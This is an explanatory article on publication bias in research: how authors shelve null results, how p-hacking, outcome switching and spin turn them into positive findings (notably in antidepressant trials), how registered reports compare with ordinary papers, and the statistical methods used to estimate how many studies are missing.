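Researchers disagree on whose behaviour the term "publication bias" covers. *The existence of publication bias and risk factors for its occurrence* (1990) defines it as a tendency of investigators, reviewers and editors. Brodeur and colleagues reserve it for reviewers and editors, so an author's decision to shelve a study does not count. Their finding that journals show little publication bias is therefore consistent with authors leaving many null results unpublished.

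Authors do most of the filtering themselves, since nearly all the gap in the TESS studies opened before submission. They do so because of what they expect from journals. Brodeur and colleagues surveyed 143 economists and found that 30% had stopped a study in the previous five years after finding null results, and 27% had held back a paper. On average, the economists rated the importance of statistical significance to editors and reviewers at 8 out of 10. Each extra point on that scale was associated with an increase of 8 percentage points in the chance that the respondent had stopped or withheld a study.

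Brodeur and colleagues describe it as a false belief that editors and reviewers strongly prefer significant results. The belief looks exaggerated, but the experiments give it some basis. The economists Chopra and colleagues surveyed rated null studies 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality than studies with significant results, and they expected their colleagues to rate them 0.46 lower. The difference between these figures could be due to chance. If it is real, authors are reacting to a somewhat stronger prejudice than reviewers have.

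None of these studies can measure how much journals contribute in this way to the file drawer of unpublished studies. Telling reviewers to ignore statistical significance would address the prejudice that the experiments found, but authors would also have to trust reviewers to comply.

Authors who expect rejection can also change the paper instead of shelving it. In the same survey, 46% admitted that they had at least once reported only some of the outcomes they examined, and 24% that they had altered a hypothesis to fit the results. Brodeur and colleagues think the true shares are probably higher, because people tend to understate such behavior even in anonymous surveys.

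## Null results rewritten as positive findings

Authors can turn a null result into a positive paper by p-hacking, by reporting a different main outcome from the one they chose before the study began (outcome switching), or by describing an unfavourable result in favourable words (spin).

### How p-hacking works

Suppose one of the teams testing the useless memory drill measures five unrelated outcomes. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. The chance that all five do so is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so there is a 23% chance of at least one significant result. If the team reports only that result, readers will assume the risk of a false alarm was 5%.

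*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated 12 p-hacking strategies. When a researcher could choose among ten unrelated outcomes, about 40% of the simulated studies of a non-existent effect produced a significant result. The rate was lower when the outcomes were correlated, as they usually are in practice, but larger samples did not reduce it.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated some common habits of experimental psychologists, again with no real effect to find.

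| What the researcher does | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Runs one planned test | 5% |
| Tests two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Adds ten participants per group if the result is not significant with 20 | 7.7% |
| Tries the analysis with and without gender | 11.7% |
| Runs three versions of the experiment and may leave one out | 12.6% |
| Does all of these | 60.7% |

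Checking the results more often raises the false-positive rate. When there is no real effect, a researcher who starts with ten participants per group, tests again after adding each new participant per group, and stops at a significant result or at 50 per group will get a false positive 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cited a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results.

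"False-Positive Psychology" (2011) reports a real experiment in which p-hacking supported the impossible conclusion that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

Simmons and colleagues reported those numbers truthfully, then disclosed what they had left out. They had tested 34 students, some of whom had heard a children's song instead, and had analysed the data after roughly every ten participants. They had asked the students their fathers' ages and recorded ten other measures, including political orientation and how much the students would enjoy eating at a diner. The age difference was significant only after they adjusted for the father's age. Without that adjustment, the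 p-value was 0.33.

Researchers can turn a null result into a positive finding without intending to deceive. Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that most datasets allow several defensible analyses, and that a researcher who hopes for an effect can easily find reasons to prefer the one that shows it.

Researchers disagree about how much damage p-hacking does. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) text-mined published p-values and concluded that p-hacking was widespread. However, they thought its effect was weak compared with the real effects being measured, and that it probably did not drastically change the conclusions of meta-analyses. In *Tempest in a teacup*, Gupta and Bosco (2023) examined more than a million correlations from research on organisations and also found that p-hacking was detectable but small.

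Part of this evidence comes from studies that look for an excess of p-values just below 0.05, but some kinds of p-hacking don't produce one. If a team tests five unrelated outcomes of an ineffective drill and reports the first significant one, its p-value is as likely to be below 0.025 as between 0.025 and 0.05. These studies may therefore underestimate how often researchers choose among outcomes.

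### Switching the main outcome

Before a clinical trial begins, its investigators are supposed to name a primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment, and list any others as secondary. Because they commit to one main test, a useless treatment has only a 5% chance of appearing to work. If they can replace the primary outcome after seeing the data, that chance is no longer limited to 5%.

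In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Investigators had specified an average of 12 secondary outcomes per trial. If 12 outcomes were independent and the treatment did nothing, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was statistically significant.

Goldacre and colleagues compared trial papers from five journals with the protocol or registry entry that predated each trial. The papers correctly reported 76% of the prespecified primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new. All five journals endorsed a reporting standard that allows investigators to change outcomes as long as they disclose the change.

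The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 80% of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect a trial's main results.

A discrepancy is not necessarily an attempt to hide a null result. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies checked the direction of the changes, and switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a check of gastroenterology trials, reported major discrepancies in 76 of 285. In 32 of the 76, the investigators measured the outcome at a different time from the one they registered, and in 13 they promoted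 a secondary outcome to primary.

The largest synthesis, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), combined 70 articles covering 6,314 studies. It estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. In one example, investigators testing an ultrasound procedure for tremor registered the severity of complications as their primary outcome, but the published paper reported improvement in hand tremor as the primary outcome.

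Many of the 70 articles did not record whether investigators had disclosed the changes, so the estimate may include some changes that were properly explained. But disclosure seems to be rare. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that primary outcomes wholly or partly disagreed with the registry in 222 of 466 papers, and only four papers gave specific reasons.

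### Spin

Authors can report the right outcome accurately and still give readers the wrong impression of it. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) defines spin as reporting that distorts how readers interpret results and makes them look more favourable. For example, authors may write that a drug was well tolerated and helped one group of patients, when the trial's main finding was that it did no better than a placebo.

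In 1986, investigators testing the antidepressant fluoxetine, later sold as Prozac, found a p-value of 0.10 for their primary outcome but still concluded that the drug's effect was "significantly more marked than the effect produced by placebo".

Spin is common in papers on trials whose primary outcome was not significant. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* cites earlier reviews that found it in the main text of 67% of such papers in cardiology and in 56% of papers in psychology and psychiatry. These percentages are less exact than they look because judging spin is more subjective than checking a registry.

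A meta-analyst who copies the numbers from a spun paper will still get the right estimate of the effect, but doctors who read only the abstract may not. In a randomised experiment, readers of spun abstracts judged the treatments more beneficial than readers of abstracts without spin did.

### The antidepressant trials

Readers of a journal article usually cannot tell what analysis its authors originally planned. For antidepressants, the FDA has a separate record. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application and specify its methods in advance. It then submits the results obtained with those methods, along with the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis.

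In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used FDA files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The trials included 12,564 patients. Turner had been a medical reviewer at the FDA, and his co-author Robert Rosenthal had named the file drawer problem. The researchers searched the literature for an article on each trial, then asked the manufacturers about trials for which they found none.

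Few of the articles identified a primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues treated the first drug-placebo comparison in the results section as the article's main finding. They compared that finding with the FDA's judgment on the primary outcome specified in advance. The trials the FDA considered "questionable" included those with no significant result on the primary outcome but significant results on several secondary ones.

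| FDA's verdict | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable (12) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative (24) | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| All (74) | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive in print. In the FDA's files, 38 of the 74 trials (51%) were positive.

In all 11 trials whose findings changed from questionable or negative to positive, the drug did not beat the placebo significantly on the primary outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a favourable result on another measure.

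The journals also made the drugs look more effective than they were. In the FDA's data, patients on the drugs improved by an average of 0.31 standard deviations more than patients on placebo. In the journal articles the average was 0.41, or 32% higher. The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% across the 12 drugs.

A researcher who relied on the journals' figure would plan a trial that was too small. About 190 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41, but only about a 57% chance of detecting one of 0.31. Trials planned this way would therefore produce more null results.

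When Turner and colleagues combined all the FDA's data on each antidepressant, every drug was better than placebo. They could not tell whether companies and authors had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

They counted 23 trials as unpublished, but they had excluded articles that covered several trials at once. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that 32 had no article of their own. Only nine of these were completely unpublished, and the rest had appeared in papers that pooled several trials. The pooled papers seldom reported how the individual trials had turned out. Only 12% examined the original question of whether the drug worked better than placebo, and only 5% reached a negative conclusion, always about safety. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine contributed data to 44 publications.

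### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013 in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. The FDA's files contained 30 trials, 15 positive and 15 negative. Journals published all the positive trials as positive, and seven of the negative ones (47%) as negative. For the older drugs, the share of negative trials published as negative was 11% (four of 37) by the 2022 paper's count, or 8% (three of 36) by the original count.

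Effect sizes were also inflated less for the newer drugs, by 0.05 (0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals) compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The proportional inflation fell less, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs had a smaller effect. The inflation disappeared when Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but this analysis left out many of the doses that had done badly.

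Six of the remaining eight negative trials were unpublished. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared together in one favourable paper. It used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and with that method the combined result was significant. Turner and colleagues combined the FDA-reported results for the two trials and found an effect of 0.10 (p = 0.27).

All eight trials involved either desvenlafaxine or vilazodone. The companies behind the two most recent drugs had reported every trial in line with the FDA's verdict. With only four drugs, a general improvement is hard to distinguish from differences between companies. Turner and colleagues thought that new rules on registering trials had probably played a major role, but acknowledged that lawsuits and attention to antidepressants might have brought change anyway.

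### How the losses add up

Non-publication, outcome switching and spin can each remove some of the negative results that the others leave. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) followed 105 antidepressant trials through all three, combining the original 74 trials with 31 of newer drugs.

| Stage | Trials that look positive | Trials that do not | Share positive |
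|---|---|---|---|
| All trials, by the FDA's verdict | 53 | 52 | 50% |
| Published trials, by the FDA's verdict | 52 | 25 | 68% |
| After omitted or switched outcomes | 62 | 15 | 81% |
| After abstracts that claimed the drug worked | 67 | 10 | 87% |
| After milder spin | 73 | 4 | 95% |

Only four of the 77 published trials were plainly reported as showing that the drug was no more effective than placebo. Six were reported with milder spin, such as a claim that the drug was at least numerically better.

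The trials' completion dates support the idea that reporting has improved. The negative trials that remained unpublished had all finished before 2004. All 25 trials that finished in 2004 or later had been published, including nine negative ones.

### Citation bias

Even when negative trials are published, they tend to be cited less often. De Vries and colleagues found that positive antidepressant trials had received an average of 92 citations and negative ones 32. Negative trials with spin in the abstract averaged 36 citations, compared with 25 for those with a clearly negative abstract, though that difference could easily be due to chance. On these averages, fewer than one in 50 citations of the published trials would be to a paper that clearly reported a negative result.

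The preference for positive trials may partly reflect where they were published. They appeared in more prominent journals, and authors may cite papers from those journals more often whatever the results.

The size of citation bias varies by field. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found that positive studies of the chemical bisphenol A were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones, and a meta-analysis across several fields found a similar figure. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* reports a much larger gap for tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Researchers cited positive trials more than three times as often as neutral ones and nearly ten times as often as negative ones.

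### The same pattern without a drug company

Companies have a financial stake in their antidepressants, but trials of psychotherapy also go unpublished. Driessen, Hollon and colleagues (2015), in *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*, traced 55 trials of treatments for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Thirteen had not been published. Adding the unpublished results they obtained to the published comparisons with control conditions lowered the average effect from 0.52 to 0.39 standard deviations. The unpublished data came from only six comparisons, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

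de Vries and colleagues looked for spin in the same field. A meta-analysis had classed 49 of 142 psychotherapy papers (35%) as negative, but only 12 abstracts (8%) concluded that the therapy was no better than the control. Without a record of each trial's original primary outcome, they could not say which of the other abstracts were misleading.

### Why counting unpublished trials is not enough

In the 2008 study, rewriting accounted for about half of the gap between the share of positive trials in the journals and the share in the FDA's files. If the 23 unpublished trials had stayed missing but the other 51 had been reported faithfully, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have looked positive. Rewriting 11 of the remaining 14 as positive raised the share to 94%.

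Effect sizes show a similar pattern. In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.31 across all the trials and 0.37 across the published ones. In the journal articles it was 0.41. Leaving out unpublished trials therefore raised the average by about 0.06, and rewriting results raised it by about another 0.04.

A reader who knew that 23 trials were missing and counted them all as failures would still have concluded that 48 of the 74 trials, or 65%, were successful, whereas the FDA judged 51% to be positive. Statistical corrections for missing studies have a similar weakness, because they start from the effect sizes that authors chose to publish. The reader would have needed the FDA's files or the original protocols to correct for the rewritten trials.

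## What gets published when acceptance comes before the results

Most studies have no public plan that readers could compare with the published paper. With a registered report, the journal reviews the study's plan and accepts the study in principle before the researchers collect any data, so the editor decides without knowing the findings. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), a guide for neuropsychologists.

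### Two rounds of review

Suppose a team wants to test the memory drill this way. At Stage 1 it sends the journal an introduction, hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the design can answer it, and they can ask for changes before the team collects any data. They might ask for 400 students instead of 100, which would make a null result far more informative. If the editor is satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish the final paper whatever the results, provided the team follows the agreed methods and adds an appropriate discussion.

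The team then runs the study and submits the full paper for Stage 2. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers check that the introduction and hypotheses match the approved version and that the authors followed the registered procedures precisely. Authors may add analyses they thought of later, but reviewers judge whether these are justified and informative. They also look at quality checks that do not depend on the hypothesis. For example, if every student had scored full marks, the exam could not have shown a benefit even if the drill worked.

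Stage 1 prevents journals from rejecting a paper because of its results. It also addresses the fear of rejection, which most of the TESS researchers gave as their reason for abandoning null results. Stage 2 makes it hard to present a null result as a positive one, because reviewers have the original list of outcomes and can see when a team that measured five reports only the one that reached significance. Spin is harder to prevent, since reviewers still have to judge whether the discussion is fair. The Center for Open Science quotes Chris Chambers, who edits registered reports at *Cortex*, as saying that authors' incentives change "from producing the most beautiful story to the most accurate one".

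Authors can still abandon a study after in-principle acceptance, although they have less reason to, and later researchers can still ignore a published null result. O'Mahony (2023) found in a Cardiff University doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, that papers with more supported hypotheses received more citations, among both registered reports and ordinary papers.

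### How often registered reports find what they predicted

To test whether the format changes what journals publish, researchers need to know how often ordinary papers report positive results. They usually measure this with the method from Fanelli (2010), *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*. Fanelli searched 10,837 journals for papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis" or a close variant, and took a random sample when a discipline had more than 150 such papers. He then read the abstract or full text and counted a paper as positive if it reported full or partial support for the hypothesis. If a paper tested several hypotheses, he scored only the first.

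Of the 2,434 papers in Fanelli's sample, 2,045 (84%) were positive. Space science had the lowest rate, at 70.2%, and psychology and psychiatry the highest, at 91.5%. An untrained assistant scored 20 of the papers and agreed with him on 18. But Fanelli knew which discipline each paper came from, so his expectations could have influenced the scores. He also acknowledged that astronomers and sociologists might use the phrase "test the hypothesis" in different situations.

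In a later count of 4,656 papers, Fanelli found that the share reporting positive results had risen from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* includes this result, with the caveat that the number of negative papers did not fall. The share rose because the number of positive papers grew faster.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) used the phrase search to draw a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. They compared these with 71 registered reports, which their preprint describes as all those published in psychology up to November 2018. They found that 96% of the ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. They thought it plausible that registered reports had reduced publication bias, the inflation of false-positive rates, or both.

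An earlier count by Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, gave a similar result. They examined 113 registered reports in psychology and biomedicine and found that the data did not support 60.5% of the 296 hypotheses stated in advance. Estimates for the traditional literature ranged from 5% to 20%. Allen and Mehler suggested that the difference could serve as an estimate of the file drawer, but p-hacking and outcome switching also keep null results out of print. Their list of registered reports dates from September 2018 and probably shares many papers with the sample of Scheel and colleagues, so the two counts should not be treated as independent evidence.

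### What a 96% rate would require

Sterling's 97% would have required nearly perfect power even if every hypothesis had been true, and the 96% in ordinary psychology papers raises the same difficulty. Before any selection, the rate depends on power, on the 5% false-alarm rate and on how many of the hypotheses are true:

positive rate = (share true × power) + (share false × 5%).

Suppose studies have 80% power, a common planning target. If every hypothesis is true, 80% of results will be positive. If half are true and the false positive rate is 5%, 42.5% will be positive, close to the 44% found in registered reports. To reach 96%, about 96% of hypotheses would have to be true even if every study had perfect power. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, a talk abstract, Scheel calls psychology's power "notoriously low" and says that this is at odds with its high rate of positive results.

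Scheel and colleagues followed Fanelli in counting partial support as positive. If researchers test a true hypothesis in two independent ways, each with 80% power, at least one test will succeed 96% of the time, so a field whose hypotheses were nearly all true could reach 96% on this measure without hiding any results. But partial support also counted as positive in the registered reports, and only 44% of those were positive, so this scoring rule cannot by itself explain the gap.

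The gap also seems too large for unpublished studies to explain alone. Suppose the studies in ordinary papers and registered reports test the same kinds of hypotheses with the same power, so that 44 in every 100 are positive. If all 44 are published, only about two of the 56 null studies can be published for the positive share of published studies to reach 96%. In the first TESS study, journals published null results about a third as often as strong ones. At that ratio, about 70% of published studies would be positive. The file drawer may be larger in psychology than among survey experiments, but otherwise the remaining 26 points would have to come from null results being turned into positive ones, for example by p-hacking, or from real differences between the two groups of papers.

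### Are the two groups of papers comparable?

Nobody randomly assigned studies to become registered reports or ordinary papers, so the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the format.

Replications are an obvious example, because researchers often repeat a study when they doubt its result. Early supporters of registered reports had replications in mind. A 2014 special issue of the journal *Social Psychology* consisted of 15 registered reports. In its introduction, *Registered Reports*, Brian Nosek and Daniël Lakens, who later co-wrote the 2021 comparison, argued that replications and negative results matter for theory but that researchers had few incentives to produce either. In Allen and Mehler's count, the data failed to support 66.0% of the hypotheses in replications and 54.5% of those in new research, but even the lower figure is far above the usual 5% to 20%. According to O'Mahony,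 the positive rate that Scheel and colleagues found for registered reports varied only between 43% and 50% depending on whether they included replications.

Authors may also save their riskier ideas for registered reports. Testing such ideas will probably produce null results, which are hard to publish in ordinary papers, and in-principle acceptance removes that risk. O'Mahony mentions this speculation and the possibility that the format attracts unusually conscientious researchers. Either could lower the rate of positive results in registered reports even if researchers concealed nothing in ordinary papers.

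Differences in power probably work in the opposite direction. Journals often demand high power for registered reports, and *Nature Human Behaviour* requires at least 95% for every conventional significance test. Registered reports should therefore have a higher positive rate than ordinary papers if the two test equally plausible hypotheses. At 95% power, a positive rate of 44% would mean that about 43% of the hypotheses were true, compared with 52% at 80% power.

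Scheel and colleagues also worried that scoring only the first hypothesis in each paper might have exaggerated the gap. Researchers might put a supported hypothesis first in an ordinary paper but keep to the planned order in a registered report. Fanelli's data suggest the reverse. In his sample, papers with several hypotheses were more likely than others to report a negative result for the first, perhaps because researchers like to reject one idea before presenting a better one.

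#### The Cardiff comparison

O'Mahony avoided this problem by scoring every hypothesis. She also matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. In the earlier comparison, only three journals supplied papers of both kinds, so stricter editorial policies at the journals that accept registered reports could have caused some of the difference.

Of the 510 papers, 381 contained a hypothesis that the coders could identify. On average, the registered reports found full or partial support for 46% of their hypotheses, and the ordinary papers for 78%. For full support alone, the figures were 35% and 62%. O'Mahony considered her results very similar to those of Scheel and colleagues. Registered reports had almost the same support rate in both studies, but the gap between them and ordinary papers was 32 points in her study and 52 in the earlier one,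 because the ordinary papers in hers scored much lower. The closer matching, the scoring of every hypothesis, or both could explain the difference.

Differences in the choice of hypotheses might explain the remaining gap. If each hypothesis had one test with 80% power, 76% of the hypotheses in ordinary papers would have to be true to produce the observed rates of full support, compared with 40% in registered reports. That difference is large, but not absurd if researchers save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports. The explanation is much harder to believe if ordinary studies have lower power. At 50% power, they could not reach a 62% rate of full support even if every hypothesis were true.

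The coders in both studies knew which papers were registered reports, and many hypotheses were too vague to score easily. O'Mahony had expected registered reports to state their hypotheses more clearly than ordinary papers, but found no difference. She did not preregister her own study, because she was developing the scoring rules as she went along.

*The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) found a rate well below 96% in sports science. It examined 2,006 articles, only 10% of them preregistered, and the results supported the hypothesis in 55.5% of the 1,206 articles that stated one. Sports scientists may be more willing than psychologists to publish null results, or the scoring may have been stricter. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the gap between two groups scored by the same people is more informative.

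### Preregistration without a promise to publish

Researchers can also preregister a study by posting their hypotheses and analysis plan in a public registry before they see the data. Unlike a registered report, ordinary preregistration does not require reviewers to approve the plan or a journal to agree to publish the paper. Authors can still leave a null result unpublished, and a journal can still reject it.

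van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. They left out registered reports so that they could isolate the effect of preregistration. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered studies but found almost no difference, with averages of 69% and 68%.

Two earlier comparisons had found a gap in positive results, but both had grouped registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies. Schäfer and Schwarz found 64% positive results in their combined group and 79% in ordinary papers. Toth and colleagues found 48% in theirs and more than 60% in studies that were not preregistered.

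| Comparison | Papers with a plan made in advance | Results scored | Positive, with plan | Positive, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony | Registered reports | All hypotheses | 46% | 78% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Registered reports and preregistered studies | Main finding | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistered studies | All hypotheses | 69% | 68% |

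The pattern is what we would expect if registered reports keep null results from going unpublished but preregistration alone does not. Van den Akker and colleagues could study only published papers, so their sample excluded any preregistered null results that researchers had left unpublished.

Their scoring may also have hidden a real difference. In the preregistered papers, they counted only results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. The other papers had no plan to consult, so they counted every result not presented as exploratory or as a check on the method. Those results probably included minor tests that the studies were not designed around, which would lower the positive rate. The preregistered studies were also larger, with a median sample of 216 compared with 116, which should have raised their positive rate, but adjusting for sample size did not reveal a gap.

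A preregistration can also be too vague to constrain researchers. Allen and Mehler note that some researchers register their hypotheses without an analysis plan, which does little to prevent p-hacking. O'Mahony looked for signs of HARKing, which means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. She compared 12 registered reports with 12 ordinary papers that had preregistered plans, checking for hypotheses that were added, dropped or substantially changed before publication. She found none in the registered reports and some in the ordinary papers, but with only 12 of each, this is weak evidence.

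Ordinary preregistration has been associated with a much lower rate of positive results in at least one field. *Study preregistration* (2026) analysed a registry run by the Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh, where researchers register experiments on subjects such as psychic ability. Preregistered experiments supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, while experiments that were not preregistered supported 95 of 204 (47%). The registry held 53 studies designed to test a hypothesis, but only 38 had posted results. Some of the other 15 may have been unfinished. Researchers can't be forced to report their results to a registry, but readers can see from it that those 15 studies exist.

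### Heart trials before and after outcomes had to be declared

The effect of declaring an outcome in advance is easier to see where most studies get published anyway. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Investigators had published 88% of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin looked up, so a large number of unpublished results was unlikely.

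| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 (30 trials) | Published in 2000 or later (25 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Investigators registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, but none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to declare their primary and secondary outcomes. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome.

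Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have appeared positive, depending on whether the two successful trials were among the 12. That is close to the 57% before 2000. The earlier investigators could therefore have reported so many successes without having better drugs, though this does not prove that they chose their outcomes this way.

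Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the fall, because the sample was small and much else had changed around 2000. They could rule out one other explanation, that later trials more often compared drugs with effective treatments, which makes a benefit harder to show. About 60% of the trials used a placebo in the earlier period and 64% in the later one. But routine heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas investigators had previously designed most trials themselves.

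According to the start dates Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public in 2000. The investigators must have registered these trials partway through, which still limited what they could change in the published paper but did not commit them from the start, as a registered report would have.

### How widely journals and researchers use the format

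More than 300 journals across many disciplines now accept registered reports, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, but that figure doesn't show how many researchers choose the format. The list that Allen and Mehler used, compiled five years after the format launched at *Cortex*, contained 127 registered reports in psychology and biomedicine. The largest sample in O'Mahony's thesis contained 359.

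Much of the added burden is time. Researchers have to pilot the study, write the analysis plan and go through peer review before they can collect data, and they often need more participants to meet high requirements for statistical power. Allen and Mehler wrote that, in their experience, the extra demands of open research practices such as these can easily double the length of a project. Laboratories that scan brains or run clinical studies may not be able to afford the samples that journals ask for.

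A researcher who expects a null result gains the most from a guarantee of publication, but few researchers know in advance that their result will be null. Early-career researchers, who do much of the work, may have only a few years to publish enough papers for their next job application. Allen and Mehler thought that hiring committees and funders would have to expect fewer papers from researchers who seek acceptance before they have results, and that employers should offer these researchers longer contracts.

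## Estimating how many studies are missing

Registered reports affect only future studies. Anyone who combines older studies has to use a literature that authors and journals have already filtered, usually without a record like the TESS archive or the FDA's files to show what is missing. Statisticians have therefore tried to infer the missing studies from the published ones. Their methods rely on assumptions about how the studies went missing, and different assumptions can lead to opposite answers from the same data.

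### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

Rosenthal's formula calculates how many hidden null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion. It uses each study's z-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A drill study with 100 students has a standard error of 2 points, so a gain of 4 points gives a z-value of 2. In a two-sided test, a z-value above 1.96 or below -1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05. Rosenthal used a one-sided test, in which only an effect in the expected direction counts and a z-value above 1.645 is enough for a p-value below 0.05.

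To combine studies, Rosenthal added up their z-values and divided by the square root of the number of studies. Ten studies with an average z-value of 2 have a combined z-value of 20/√10, or about 6.3. He then imagined adding hidden studies whose z-values average zero. These leave the sum at 20 but increase the number of studies, so the combined z-value falls. It reaches 1.645 when there are 400/2.706, or about 148, studies in total. Ten of those are the published ones, so there would have to be about 138 hidden studies. For k published studies, the formula is:

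fail-safe N = (sum of z)² / 2.706 − k.

The conclusion looks safe if nobody could plausibly have hidden 138 studies. Scargle objected that this number is too high because the z-values of hidden studies would average below zero. If the drill is useless, the z-values of all the studies ever run average zero, so once journals have published the highest 5%, the remaining 95% average about −0.11. Adding 59 such studies would reduce the sum from 20 to about 13.6, and 13.6/√69 is just under 1.645. It would therefore take 59 hidden studies to overturn the result, less than half of Rosenthal's 138.

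Even fewer hidden studies are needed to overturn the result if they include strongly unfavourable ones. Scargle imagined a file drawer containing, for every published study, a hidden one with the opposite z-value, so that the combined result is zero whatever the published results are. Ten hidden studies would then cancel the ten published ones, and seven would be enough to make the result non-significant.

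The formula can also be badly misleading when every published study is a false positive. For Scargle's 50 published studies of a non-existent effect, it gives a fail-safe number of about 3,900, so a reviewer would call the finding secure even though 950 hidden studies were enough to produce it. Because the fail-safe number grows roughly with the square of the number of published studies, a false finding looks more secure as more false positives are published.

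The psychologist Joe Hilgard argued on his blog Crystal Prison Zone (2016) that Rosenthal meant the fail-safe number to measure how many null results a conclusion could tolerate, not to test for bias. Researchers have still used it to dismiss the file drawer problem. Scargle cites a meta-analysis of ten alcohol studies whose author took a fail-safe number of 26 as a sign that the results were resistant to this problem.

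### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Small studies give less precise estimates than large ones, so their results should scatter more widely around the true effect. A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its standard error. If no studies are missing, the points form a symmetrical funnel, with the large studies close together at the narrow end and the small ones spread out on both sides.

Selective publication removes some of the small studies at the wide end of the funnel plot. If the drill truly adds 2 points and journals publish only significant, favourable results, a small study must show a much larger gain than a large one to be published.

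| Students per study | Standard error | Smallest gain that reaches significance | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | 3.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 1 point | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,600 | 0.5 points | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |

Published gains are larger in smaller studies, although the drill works equally well in all of them. Egger's test, which Matthias Egger and colleagues published in 1997, checks for this relationship by fitting a straight line to the studies' results.

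The same line can supply a corrected estimate, in a method called PET, since an imaginary study with a standard error of zero should have no bias. If equal numbers of studies of each size are published and the analyst gives precise studies more weight, PET estimates the drill's benefit at about 1.1 points, roughly half the true figure. The estimate is too low because PET fits a straight line, while the bias is almost zero for the largest studies and rises steeply for the smallest. A variant called PEESE uses the square of the standard error and estimates 1.8 points. In the combined method, PET-PEESE, analysts start with PET and switch to PEESE only if PET finds a significant positive effect.

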